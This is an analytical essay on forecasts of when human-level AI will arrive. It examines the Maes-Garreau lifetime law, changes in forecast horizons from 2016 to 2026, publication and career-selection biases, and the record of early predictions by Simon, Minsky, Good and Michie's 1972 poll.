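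Holden Karnofsky disputed Yudkowsky's comparison in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he described much of the criticism as an instruction to look at the class of forecasts that Cotra's belonged to. That argument works only if forecasts in the class really do give thirty years, and the record is less consistent than that. Scott Alexander concedes in *Bio Anchors* (2022) that the thirty-year law isn't exact, and thirty years is also outside the range of 16 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found. Convergence Analysis found that over a third of the median predictions in its 2024 review had horizons of 20 to 40 years, but most of those forecasts were also made within a few years of one another.

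In 2022 Cotra revised her median to about 2040, 18 years away, because algorithms and computing had advanced faster than she had assumed. Her forecast then no longer fit the law.

Sarma and colleagues use the term "moving horizon" for people's tendency to predict AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked, and they warn that the finding comes from a limited dataset. They discuss it as a weakness of expert surveys, and elsewhere write that early surveys revealed it. But Armstrong and Sotala's data were mostly public statements, and surveys of the time often gave much longer horizons. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists median dates of 2085 in a 2005 survey (80 years ahead), 2040 in a 2009 survey of people at an AGI conference (31 years), and 2050 in a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute (39 years).

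### After 2020

Forecasts made since 2020 allow a better test, because the same platforms and surveys have asked for a date repeatedly. We can divide the change in the predicted date by the number of years between two forecasts. The result is +1 if the date stays the same number of years ahead, 0 if the date doesn't change, and negative if forecasters move it earlier.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Change per calendar year |
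|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2024 | 2029 | 2029 | 0 |
| Musk, 2024 to 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | +1 |
| AI researchers, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | 2060 | −0.2 |
| AI researchers, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | 2047 | −13 |
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | 2050 | 2040 | −5 |
| Metaculus, 2020 to early 2024 | 2070 | 2031 | about −10 |
| Metaculus, early 2024 to early 2026 | 2031 | 2033 | +1 |

Sarma and colleagues point out that the researchers' 2023 median of 2047 was still about two decades away, and leave open whether progress had broken the old pattern. Earlier surveys suggest that the researchers had not been following that pattern. Between 2016 and 2022 their predicted date barely changed, and it was well over twenty-five years away. It came within the usual fifteen to twenty-five years only in 2023, when they suddenly expected AI much sooner.

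The median forecast on Metaculus went from above the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range to below it in about four years. In 2020 the median was about fifty years away. According to Convergence Analysis, it was 18 years away in February 2023 and 7 years away a year later. If forecasters had kept the same date, it would still have been 46 years away in 2024, and if they had kept predicting fifty years, the date would have moved to 2074. The size of the fall shows that they were responding to something, presumably the rapid progress of language models, rather than repeating a comfortable number.

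Since then the Metaculus date has slipped from 2031 to 2033, while the horizon has stayed at about seven years. Two rounded figures are not enough to establish a new moving horizon, and the question defines AGI oddly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the definition requires general robotic abilities, but not the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. It also suggests that the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

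The leaders of AI companies gave even shorter timelines. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours summarised their forecasts as two to five years, and warned that they have an incentive to hype their work and raise money. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that AGI would probably come during the American presidential term that ends in January 2029. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

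A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* strongly suspects technology executives of updating their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. Musk fits that description, but Amodei does not. In 2025 Amodei thought AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was quite likely within two to three years, in 2027 or 2028, and the forecast he made in January 2026 covers the same two years. Altman is in between. In 2023 he thought AGI could be four or five years away, and over the next two years his latest date moved about a year later.

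Some people expected to wait longer. Late in 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put AGI a decade away. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, had a median estimate of about 2043 in January 2023, which was twenty years away, in the middle of the old fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "still decades away or longer".

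But only three of the 74 predictions from 2025 in jessicata's list are filed under dates 16 to 25 years away. One is Ng's, which gives no year. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever expected AI that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years, and Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, expected the next paradigm of AI in 5 to 25. jessicata files both under the last year of the range. Armstrong's midpoint rule would put them 12 and 15 years away, leaving only Ng's at 16 to 25 years. The list deliberately favours near-term predictions, so it exaggerates how far opinion has moved, but over a third of the predictions in the MIRI dataset were 16 to 25 years away.

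### What short horizons do to the lifetime test

Assuming a lifespan of 80, AI researchers who accepted the 2016 survey's horizon of 45 years could expect to see human-level AI only if they were under 35. By 2023 the horizon was 24 years, which raised the age limit to 56. With the seven years that Metaculus gave in early 2026, the limit is 73. For the same group of people, the change in horizon alone could take the mild version of the Maes-Garreau law from mostly false to almost entirely true in ten years, even if nobody's attitude to death changed.

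When the predicted date is less than ten years away, almost every forecaster under seventy can expect to live to see it. This is true whether they dread AI, hope it will cure their illness, or have never thought about either. If 95% of the predictions in a new collection fell within the forecasters' lifetimes, this would show only that forecasters expect AI soon and that few of them are very old, so it would not support Kelly's law.

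The strict version has the opposite problem, because at a horizon of seven years only people aged 68 to 78 can have a predicted date within five years of their expected death. A thirty-year-old's predicted date would fall 43 years before their expected death. Recent predictions by young forecasters therefore contradict the idea that people generally put AI near the end of their lives, but they don't rule out that a few forecasters are strongly influenced by their own mortality.

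One reader of jessicata's list thought that the older people on it, who were usually researchers, tended to expect progress later. That is the opposite of what the strict law predicts, though a list chosen for its near-term predictions can't establish that pattern. The informative cases now are forecasters over seventy and people who still think AI is decades away, because their predicted dates could fall either within their lifetimes or after them. But many in the second group, like Ng, don't give a year.

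## Which opinions become public predictions, and how large is the bias?

Andrew Ng said in public that he expected a long wait. Many people who agree with him have presumably never said so, and collections of predictions omit their opinions. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to speak, a collection will contain too many short horizons and too many dates within the forecasters' lifetimes, even if every forecaster is sincere and the collector copies every date correctly.

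### Reasons to speak

People are more inclined to state a belief if they think others don't share it. AI Impacts points out that a web search finds more pages claiming that homeopathy works than pages denying it, which probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Similarly, someone with ordinary expectations about AI has little reason to write a book about them.

This preference for surprising views should favour very long horizons as well as very short ones. A writer in 2005 could interest readers with "ten years" or "never" more easily than with "about forty years". What counts as surprising also changes. Now that several company leaders have said AGI is a few years away, a researcher who expects to wait for decades may make a more interesting guest than one who agrees with them.

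Worry about AI's effects on society, however, makes only predictions of early arrival more likely to become public. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to discuss those effects than someone who expects it in a hundred and can leave the problem to later generations. AI Impacts thinks publishers probably also prefer the more worrying claim.

Other people writing about the future don't mention AI because they don't expect it in the period they are describing. Collectors sometimes lose a reverse prediction, that AI won't arrive by a given date, through bad coding, as they did with Mitch Kapor's side of his bet with Kurzweil, but many people never make one. AI Impacts illustrates this with ten imaginary authors writing about 2050. Their expected dates run from 2005 to 2095, one in each decade, but only the five who expect AI before 2050 mention it, so the median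 of the stated dates is 2025 instead of 2050.

Suppose all ten authors were born in 1960 and can expect to die in 2040. Four of them expect to see AI, and those four are among the five who mention it. The share of dates within the authors' lifetimes therefore doubles, from 40% among all ten to 80% among the five.

### What a milder filter does to the lifetime test

In an extreme case, authors who expect AI after 2050 say nothing about it. If they are only less likely to publish a prediction, the bias can still be large, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

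Suppose people's horizons follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose also that the chance of publishing a prediction halves for every 20 years of horizon. A person who expects AI in 20 years is then twice as likely to publish as one who expects it in 40, and four times as likely as one who expects it in 60. The number of published predictions with horizon *h* is proportional to

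exp(−(*h* − 40)² / (2 × 20²)) × 2^(−*h*/20)

The first factor is the number of people who hold the opinion, and the second is their chance of publishing it. Multiplying them gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a lower mean:

published mean = 40 − 20² × (ln 2) / 20 ≈ 26 years

The next table shows what this does to the share of dates that fall within a forecaster's lifetime.

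| Years the forecaster has left | All opinions | Published predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 38% |
| 30 | 31% | 58% |
| 50 | 69% | 88% |

For forecasters with 30 years to live, most published dates satisfy Kelly's version of the Maes-Garreau law, although fewer than a third of people with an opinion expect to live to see AI. In this example, the difference arises without any wishful thinking.

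This filter affects the strict version of the law much less. For the same forecasters, it raises the share of predicted dates within five years of death only from 17% to 19%. And because it applies equally to young and old forecasters, it can't make horizons shrink with age. Publication bias is therefore a serious problem for a count like Kelly's, but it does little to weaken the evidence against Maes's pattern.

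The size of the shift depends on how much people disagree. If the standard deviation were 10 years instead of 20, the same filter would lower the mean by only three and a half years. The effects of several such filters add up. With the standard deviation at 20, a second filter of equal strength, perhaps applied by publishers, would bring the original mean of 40 years down to about 12.

Oddly, about a tenth of the published horizons in the example are negative, meaning that the forecaster thinks AI has already arrived. But when the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22% did say that AGI was already here, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Excluding the negative horizons from the example lowers the share of published dates within 30 years from 58% to 53%.

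### Reasons to keep quiet

Some pressures work in the opposite direction. Researchers who had lived through the bust of the 1980s reportedly treated predictions as taboo, which should mostly have silenced those tempted to give an early date.

However, many people had also moved their predicted dates later after the bust. If the silent researchers were among them, their silence removed long horizons from the record and made it look more optimistic. We don't know which effect was larger. The taboo also differs from the filter in the calculation because it applied mainly to older people. If older researchers who expected AI soon kept quiet, the collections would lack the people who could have shown horizons shrinking with age.

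Some people who worry about AI say little about why they expect it soon, in case a good argument helps someone build it. Short timelines have also seemed crazy to much of the public, which is a reason to keep them private in some company.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which reports a survey about computers with subjective experience, may contain some evidence of this reluctance. Experts in the survey also guessed how their own group would answer. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed, on average, that their group's median probability of digital minds by 2040 would be 32%, but it was 50%. If people rarely hear colleagues give an early date, they may underestimate how many colleagues expect one.

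But they may also have thought they knew more than their peers. Or the survey may have attracted people with short timelines, in which case 32% could be about right for the profession. The result is also only indirect evidence about human-level AI, because a computer might have experiences without matching human abilities, or the reverse.

### How short forecasts spread

Journalists and readers choose which predictions to repeat. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with quotations from three of the most alarmed and influential people in AI safety. One of them is Daniel Kokotajlo. A year earlier, he had moved his estimate to about 2030, but he now wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all.

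Mother Jones also reports that most people in this community still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Someone collecting predictions from the article could easily record Kokotajlo's, which has a name and a year attached, but would have trouble recording the majority view because it has no named forecaster or specific year.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, reached many people who would never read a technical forecast, helped by a website with animated graphics and a video. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario represents its authors' mode, the single most likely date, which is earlier than their median. So although the title looks like a prediction that AI will arrive in 2027, someone can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AI will probably arrive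 later. Under AI Impacts' rules, that person's minPY would have to be later than 2027.

So selection affects which part of their own opinion people describe, as well as who speaks. The first effect could be large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on a monthly survey known as LEAP, finds that about half the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts.

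Some people deliberately concentrate on early dates. In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer argues that most people should focus on short timelines because their work would have more effect if AI comes soon, since that future is riskier and also easier to plan for, as less will have changed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether the difference in effect is so clear. It also distinguishes the value of preparing for a timeline from its probability. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years could reasonably write only about that possibility, but recording "three years" as the date they expect would be a mistake.

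### What company leaders gain

Leaders of AI companies have commercial reasons to give early dates. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin, and that the predictions helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* thinks that competition for investors almost forces leaders to overhype their work, and compares trusting them on timelines to trusting tobacco companies on the safety of tobacco. Marcus makes a similar complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and objects that the executives who announced the Singularity in 2026 had not, as far as he knew, defined it. If he is right, nobody can assign a date to their claims.

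The leaders may be sincere despite these incentives. Someone who thinks AGI is near has a good reason to start or join a company trying to build it, so we should expect these companies' leaders to have short timelines even if nobody exaggerates. 80,000 Hours describes the leaders as a group selected to be bullish. It also says that they have the best view of the next generation of systems, and that they had been among the most accurate about recent progress.

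A constant incentive also doesn't explain well why someone's date changes. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. By May 2026 he was estimating 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline*. Google had money at stake both times. Competition may have increased the pressure to promise more, or he may have been impressed by what his company's models could do. To tell exaggeration from sincere belief, we would need to compare leaders' public dates with the ones they use privately, such as in internal plans.

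### Are AGI researchers better informed or more optimistic?

Selection can begin when people choose their careers, long before they make a prediction. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Their forecasts would then be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. This bias matters most when a forecast depends on personal judgement, since other people can check an explicit calculation.

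One group's optimism distorts a collection of predictions only if that group is overrepresented in it, as AI and AGI researchers are. They made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000 that AI Impacts sorted into groups, and about 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted them. Around half of those surveys targeted AGI researchers specifically. One commenter on *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* calls people at AGI conferences extremely self-selected, and notes that Alexander Kruel chose some of his interviewees because they worked on AGI.

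AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares the median dates of the four groups.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The medians are in the order we would expect if optimists enter the field. AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, and by at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

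But the groups are tiny. With a random sample of six people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the earliest answer to the latest, so we can learn very little from the figure of 2101. The predictions were also made over a period of at least twelve years. If one group said "thirty years" in 2000 and another said the same in 2012, their dates would differ by twelve years although their horizons were identical. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier. Comparing horizons instead of dates would show whether this timing explains the difference between the groups.

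Suppose the 18-year gap between the AGI researchers and the other AI researchers is real. AGI researchers may have been more optimistic to begin with, or they may know more about how close AGI is, or both. The data show only the total:

gap = effect of optimism + effect of knowledge

If their extra knowledge makes their dates ten years earlier, optimism accounts for the other eight years. But working on AGI might instead teach people how hard the problem is and make their dates ten years later, in which case optimism would account for 28 years.

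AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' predictions as a rough upper limit on the selection bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. This limit is valid only if expertise doesn't make people predict later dates. AI Impacts says that expertise could shift predictions in either direction and is hard to rule out as the explanation for the gaps. Its conclusion that AI predictions are probably too early by decades is therefore too strong for these data.

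Selection could have produced the whole gap. The earlier calculation can be applied to the chance of joining the AGI subfield instead of the chance of publishing. If that chance halved for every additional 15 years a person expected AI to take, the people who joined would expect AI about 18 years sooner than the group they came from, even if they knew nothing extra.

Later surveys cast doubt on whether the groups differ this much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference. Chance would produce about 20, and since many of the comparisons involve the same people, the excess may not reflect real differences. If optimism strongly influenced who joined the industry, its employees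 should have expected faster progress than the economists did.

However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, and the panel didn't compare AGI researchers with other AI researchers. The economists had also agreed to answer questions about AI every month, so they may have been unusually interested in it.

Todd, who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. In a December 2024 survey, for example, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced, computer-checked solution to one of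 these problems.

This is some evidence that the leaders knew more. But a person who always predicts fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast, even if he knows nothing, and 18 months is a short test. The forecasts Todd checked were mostly about benchmarks, revenue and other near-term results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone can expect high scores and still have a long timeline because he thinks benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI poorly. The accuracy of his benchmark forecasts would not show whether his timeline was right.

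A better test would be to ask students for a date before they choose a speciality and again ten years later. If those who became AGI researchers had already given earlier dates than their classmates as students, optimism would be the likely explanation. If their dates diverged from their classmates' only after they began work, the difference would more probably come from something they had learned, from the evidence or from their colleagues.

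### Comparing statements with surveys

Surveys can be used to estimate the size of publication bias. People answer a survey because someone asked, usually anonymously and with little effort, so they don't need an exciting opinion to take part. If similar people give later dates in surveys than in public statements, the difference may show how much the choice to speak publicly skews predictions toward earlier dates.

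AI Impacts made seven comparisons of this kind with the MIRI dataset. When a survey's respondents came from more than one group, AI Impacts gave a range for the comparable statements.

| Survey | Median of similar statements | Survey median | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
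| AGI conference, 2009 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein's online poll | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge's survey, 2005 | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts describes the size of the gap in several ways. It says "less than a decade" in its discussion of publication biases and "on the order of a decade" in its description of the dataset. Its short article on the comparison itself says less than a decade, "roughly a decade" and "roughly 0-2 decade". The last of these, which is also the widest, fits the table best.

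Even that may be too precise. The four numerical differences average just under ten years, but the largest depends on a median of 2062 for the "others", a group of about six people. AI Impacts gives 2101 for the same group in its table of group medians, perhaps because it kept editing the dataset. With 2101, the 2005 survey would be 16 years earlier than the comparable statements instead of 23 years later, and the average of the four differences would be zero.

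Kruel's interviews also complicate the comparison because AI Impacts included them on both sides. They may have supplied most of the statements by both AGI researchers and other AI researchers, so the first two rows of the table largely compare people with themselves. In the third row, the statements counted as public may mostly be answers to Kruel's emails, so this row is closer to a comparison between two surveys.

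Other problems probably make the gap look too small. A minPY is only an upper limit on the date a person expects, so some of the people who made statements must have expected AI earlier than the year recorded for them. AI Impacts notes that survey answers are more often the actual median. The figure for AI@50 is also too early, because most of those polled expected human-level AI in more than fifty years or never.

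Armstrong and Sotala also found later dates in survey data than in statements, but all their survey data came from one poll in the early 1970s, while most of the statements they collected were from recent decades. AI Impacts thinks the two sets are too different to compare. It adds that the few statements from the early period were unusually optimistic, so comparing only data from that period would probably have shown a larger gap.

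Newer figures also seem to show a larger gap. In early 2025 company leaders were predicting AGI between 2027 and 2030. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 2042 for HLMI. But the two groups are different. The survey reached researchers through the conferences and journals where they publish, so it probably included too few from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

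Forecasters also define AGI differently, which can affect their dates more than whether they were asked for a prediction or volunteered one. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Under the demanding definition they used, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Five months later, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Two-thirds of its respondents thought such a system already existed or would arrive within five years. The two surveys' median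 dates are about twenty years apart, a larger difference than AI Impacts usually found between surveys and public statements.

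## Were early predictions as over-optimistic as their reputation?

Early AI researchers owe much of their reputation for over-optimism to a few quotations made between 1957 and 1970. People who compile lists of failed predictions choose these quotations because they are short, bold and wrong, so the lists are weak evidence of what most researchers expected. Muehlhauser read many of the originals for his 2016 study. Some of the best-known predictions look different in context, but others are as bold as people say.

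### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" often appears in such lists. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry on the Boys Who Cried AI website, dates it to 1965 and cites Simon's book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, and *This week in The History of AI* traces it to another of Simon's books, *The New Science of Management Decision*. The 1965 book probably reprinted the earlier text, which would explain both dates. If so, Simon's deadline was 1980 rather than 1985.

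The archive's quotation also leaves out the start of Simon's sentence, which begins with "Technologically". The next sentence begins with "Economically", and there he argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of work, such as handling things in rough surroundings, solving certain unfamiliar problems, and serving customers face to face.

Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up by doing a job. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or repair two pipes in an hour, while a person can process ten invoices or repair one pipe. The machine is better at both jobs. But the employer gives up 50 invoices for every pipe the machine repairs, and only ten for every pipe the person repairs. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to have people repair the pipes.

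Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. This is right, because HLMI has to be cheaper than people at every task, and Simon expected employers to keep hiring people for some. But Simon did say that machines would be able to do every task within twenty years, and that ability is enough for human-level AI. The context makes his economics look sensible, but his forecast about the technology was still too optimistic.

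Simon's economics has aged well. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) examines a 1960 essay in which Simon described the corporation of 1985 and made the same argument about people and machines. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well, and contrasts them with Simon's better-known predictions about AI. People who compile failed predictions have no reason to include that essay.

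Simon had been bolder in a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics found beautiful. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years after his deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes as extreme the changes that the two men expected within about a decade. But in the same lecture Simon said only that machines would handle the full range of human problems in "a visible future". A collector who recorded 1967 as his date for human-level AI would be using the deadline he gave for chess.

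### The quotation Minsky denied

The "three to eight years" prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky comes from journalist Brad Darrach's article about a robot in the November 1970 issue of *Life* magazine. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, which Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print. Another historian, Pamela McCorduck, reports that he wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser did not know whether a copy survives.

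There are good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything, yet Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office. Raphael added that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

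In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made up the quotation, and that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. This is weaker evidence than the denial in 1970. Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1* warns that people unconsciously edit their memories of predictions that turned out wrong. In 1970 the deadline had not yet passed, so Minsky had no failure to explain away.

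Muehlhauser found no remark of this kind by McCarthy from before 1977, but McCarthy told a colleague in April 1972 that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred. So at least one of Minsky's close associates held this view within eighteen months of the article, which makes Minsky's recollection a little more plausible.

Minsky was an optimist even if we disregard the *Life* quotation. In 1961, aged 33, he said machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, which suggests a date in the 1990s. That is about twenty years later than the date in the *Life* quotation, but still too early.

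The 1961 remark is also an unusual case for the Maes-Garreau law, because Minsky gave his own lifetime as the limit. Assuming a lifespan of 80, his limit was about 2007. The remark fits Kelly's version of the law by definition, but we can't tell whether Minsky expected AI near the end of his life or much earlier.

Darrach also reported opinions that the lists leave out. He wrote that many other AI researchers found Minsky's timetable too hopeful and commonly asked for fifteen years instead, and that many computer scientists regarded talk of autonomous machines as hoopla. These reports may be as unreliable as his quotation from Minsky, but anyone who trusts the article enough to use that quotation has no good reason to ignore them.

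### Good's dates were as bold as reported

I. J. Good did make the predictions people remember him for. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then advance explosively, and human scientists might have to take a secondary role. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

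He introduced the date with "For what it is worth" and acknowledged that machine intelligence might turn out to have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that there was none. His 1959 estimate was also conditional. He thought it odds on that someone would build a really useful artificial brain in the next hundred years, and estimated that, if so, it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989.

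These conditions affect how a collector should record the dates. Suppose Good gave a 70% chance that someone would build the brain within the century and, if so, a 50% chance that it would happen by 1979. His overall probability of AI by 1979 would be 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and it would not reach 50% until a later year.

I. J. Good's 1965 estimate put an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, so his later date of about 1994 would not be much of a delay. Even with its margin of ten years, that date passed without such a machine.

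### What 67 computer scientists said in 1972

Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent enthusiasts. The best evidence about other researchers of the period is a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists by Donald Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. Michie describes the respondents as working in or close to the field (*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, *Nature*, 1973).

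Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives to show that Michie had run the poll himself, which AI Impacts had thought unclear. Michie first gave the questionnaire to the participants in a small conference on Lake Como in June 1972, with one copy for the first day and another for the last. He later sent it to the 67 computer scientists. One question asked when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years.

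Muehlhauser gives the results from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*.

| Expected wait for human-level AI | Dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the number of respondents as 63 instead of 67 and doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Michie polled 67 people and a few skipped this question. He refers to "those replying" to a different question, which suggests people could leave questions blank.

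Neither 63 nor 67 respondents fits the percentages, because no whole number of people out of 63 rounds to 42%, and none out of 67 rounds to 32%. Sixty answers split into 16, 19 and 25 would produce all three percentages, but the mismatch may just be a rounding error. Whichever total is right, only about a quarter of the respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years.

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace pointed out in 2015 that almost all later surveys had shorter median waits, mostly thirty to forty years. The questionnaire seems to have offered only five options, so some people who would have said thirty-five years may have chosen fifty.

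The 42% were right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022. The 27% were wrong. Those who chose fifty years were also too early, but perhaps not by much if most respondents to the 2026 Cybernews poll are right that AGI is here or close.

The poll is also evidence against the mild version of the Maes-Garreau law. Assuming a lifespan of 80, anyone over thirty in 1972 would have died before 2022. If most respondents were over thirty, and those who chose fifty years meant roughly that, nearly three-quarters of respondents expected human-level AI only after their deaths. In the MIRI dataset, only slightly more than half of the predictions fell after the forecaster's expected death. The exact share in the poll is uncertain because Michie did not publish the respondents' ages and the answer options were coarse.

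### How the poll disappeared from the data

The original MIRI dataset included Michie's poll as a single prediction of fifty years. Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980, plus an entry credited to Firschein and Coles that seems to be an accidental duplicate of Michie's poll.

Suppose that all eleven predicted AI within twenty years. If the poll counts as one prediction, then 11 of the 12 early predictions (92%) were for twenty years or less. If we instead count each of the poll's 63 respondents separately, about 17 of them gave such an answer, which brings the total to 28 out of 74 (38%), and the median answer becomes fifty years. The original list therefore makes long waits look like a rare opinion, although most of the people whose views we know expected them.

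AI Impacts removed the poll and the other surveys from its revised list, so a graph of that list doesn't show the majority view of 1972.

### Evidence that the founders really were optimistic

The field's founders may have been over-optimistic despite the poll. The revised list keeps six statements from before 1980, and according to AI Impacts, all six predicted a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each statement had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

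That calculation treats the six statements as independent. But the earliest AI scientists knew one another, and in 1961 Minsky said he believed that Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. If the six statements represent only four independent opinions, the probability rises to about 6%. The early statements were probably still unusually optimistic, but a probability of 6% is weaker evidence of that than 1.6%.

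Histories of the field support the same conclusion. Muehlhauser got the impression from them that some of the earliest researchers, though not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades of work. Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. Some researchers believed a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Others thought psychologists would soon work out how people think, and programmers could then write programs that worked the same way.

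These expectations were less foolish than they now seem. Armstrong reread the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, and found it careful and plausible. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people had managed before, so it was reasonable to think that understanding English would be easier. Nobody had noticed that the tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines. Armstrong thinks the organisers should have expressed more uncertainty, but he also says that predictions this plausible rarely turn out so wrong.

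Michie's 67 respondents answered later, after some of the field's setbacks, and might have given much shorter horizons in 1960. In 1966 an official US committee reported that useful machine translation was not in prospect, and the government cancelled its funding. Michie called language interpretation the graveyard of many well-financed projects. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a highly critical report on AI research in 1972.

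The early statements may be more optimistic than the poll because opinions had changed, or because optimists were more likely to make statements. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If a third of Michie's respondents would have given a horizon below 30 years, six people picked at random from the group would all have done so only about once in 700 tries.

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive. He suggests that many early AI scientists may have been sceptical but had less reason than the optimists to write about the question. A reader of *Michie and overoptimism* points out that Michie's respondents did not select themselves in this way.

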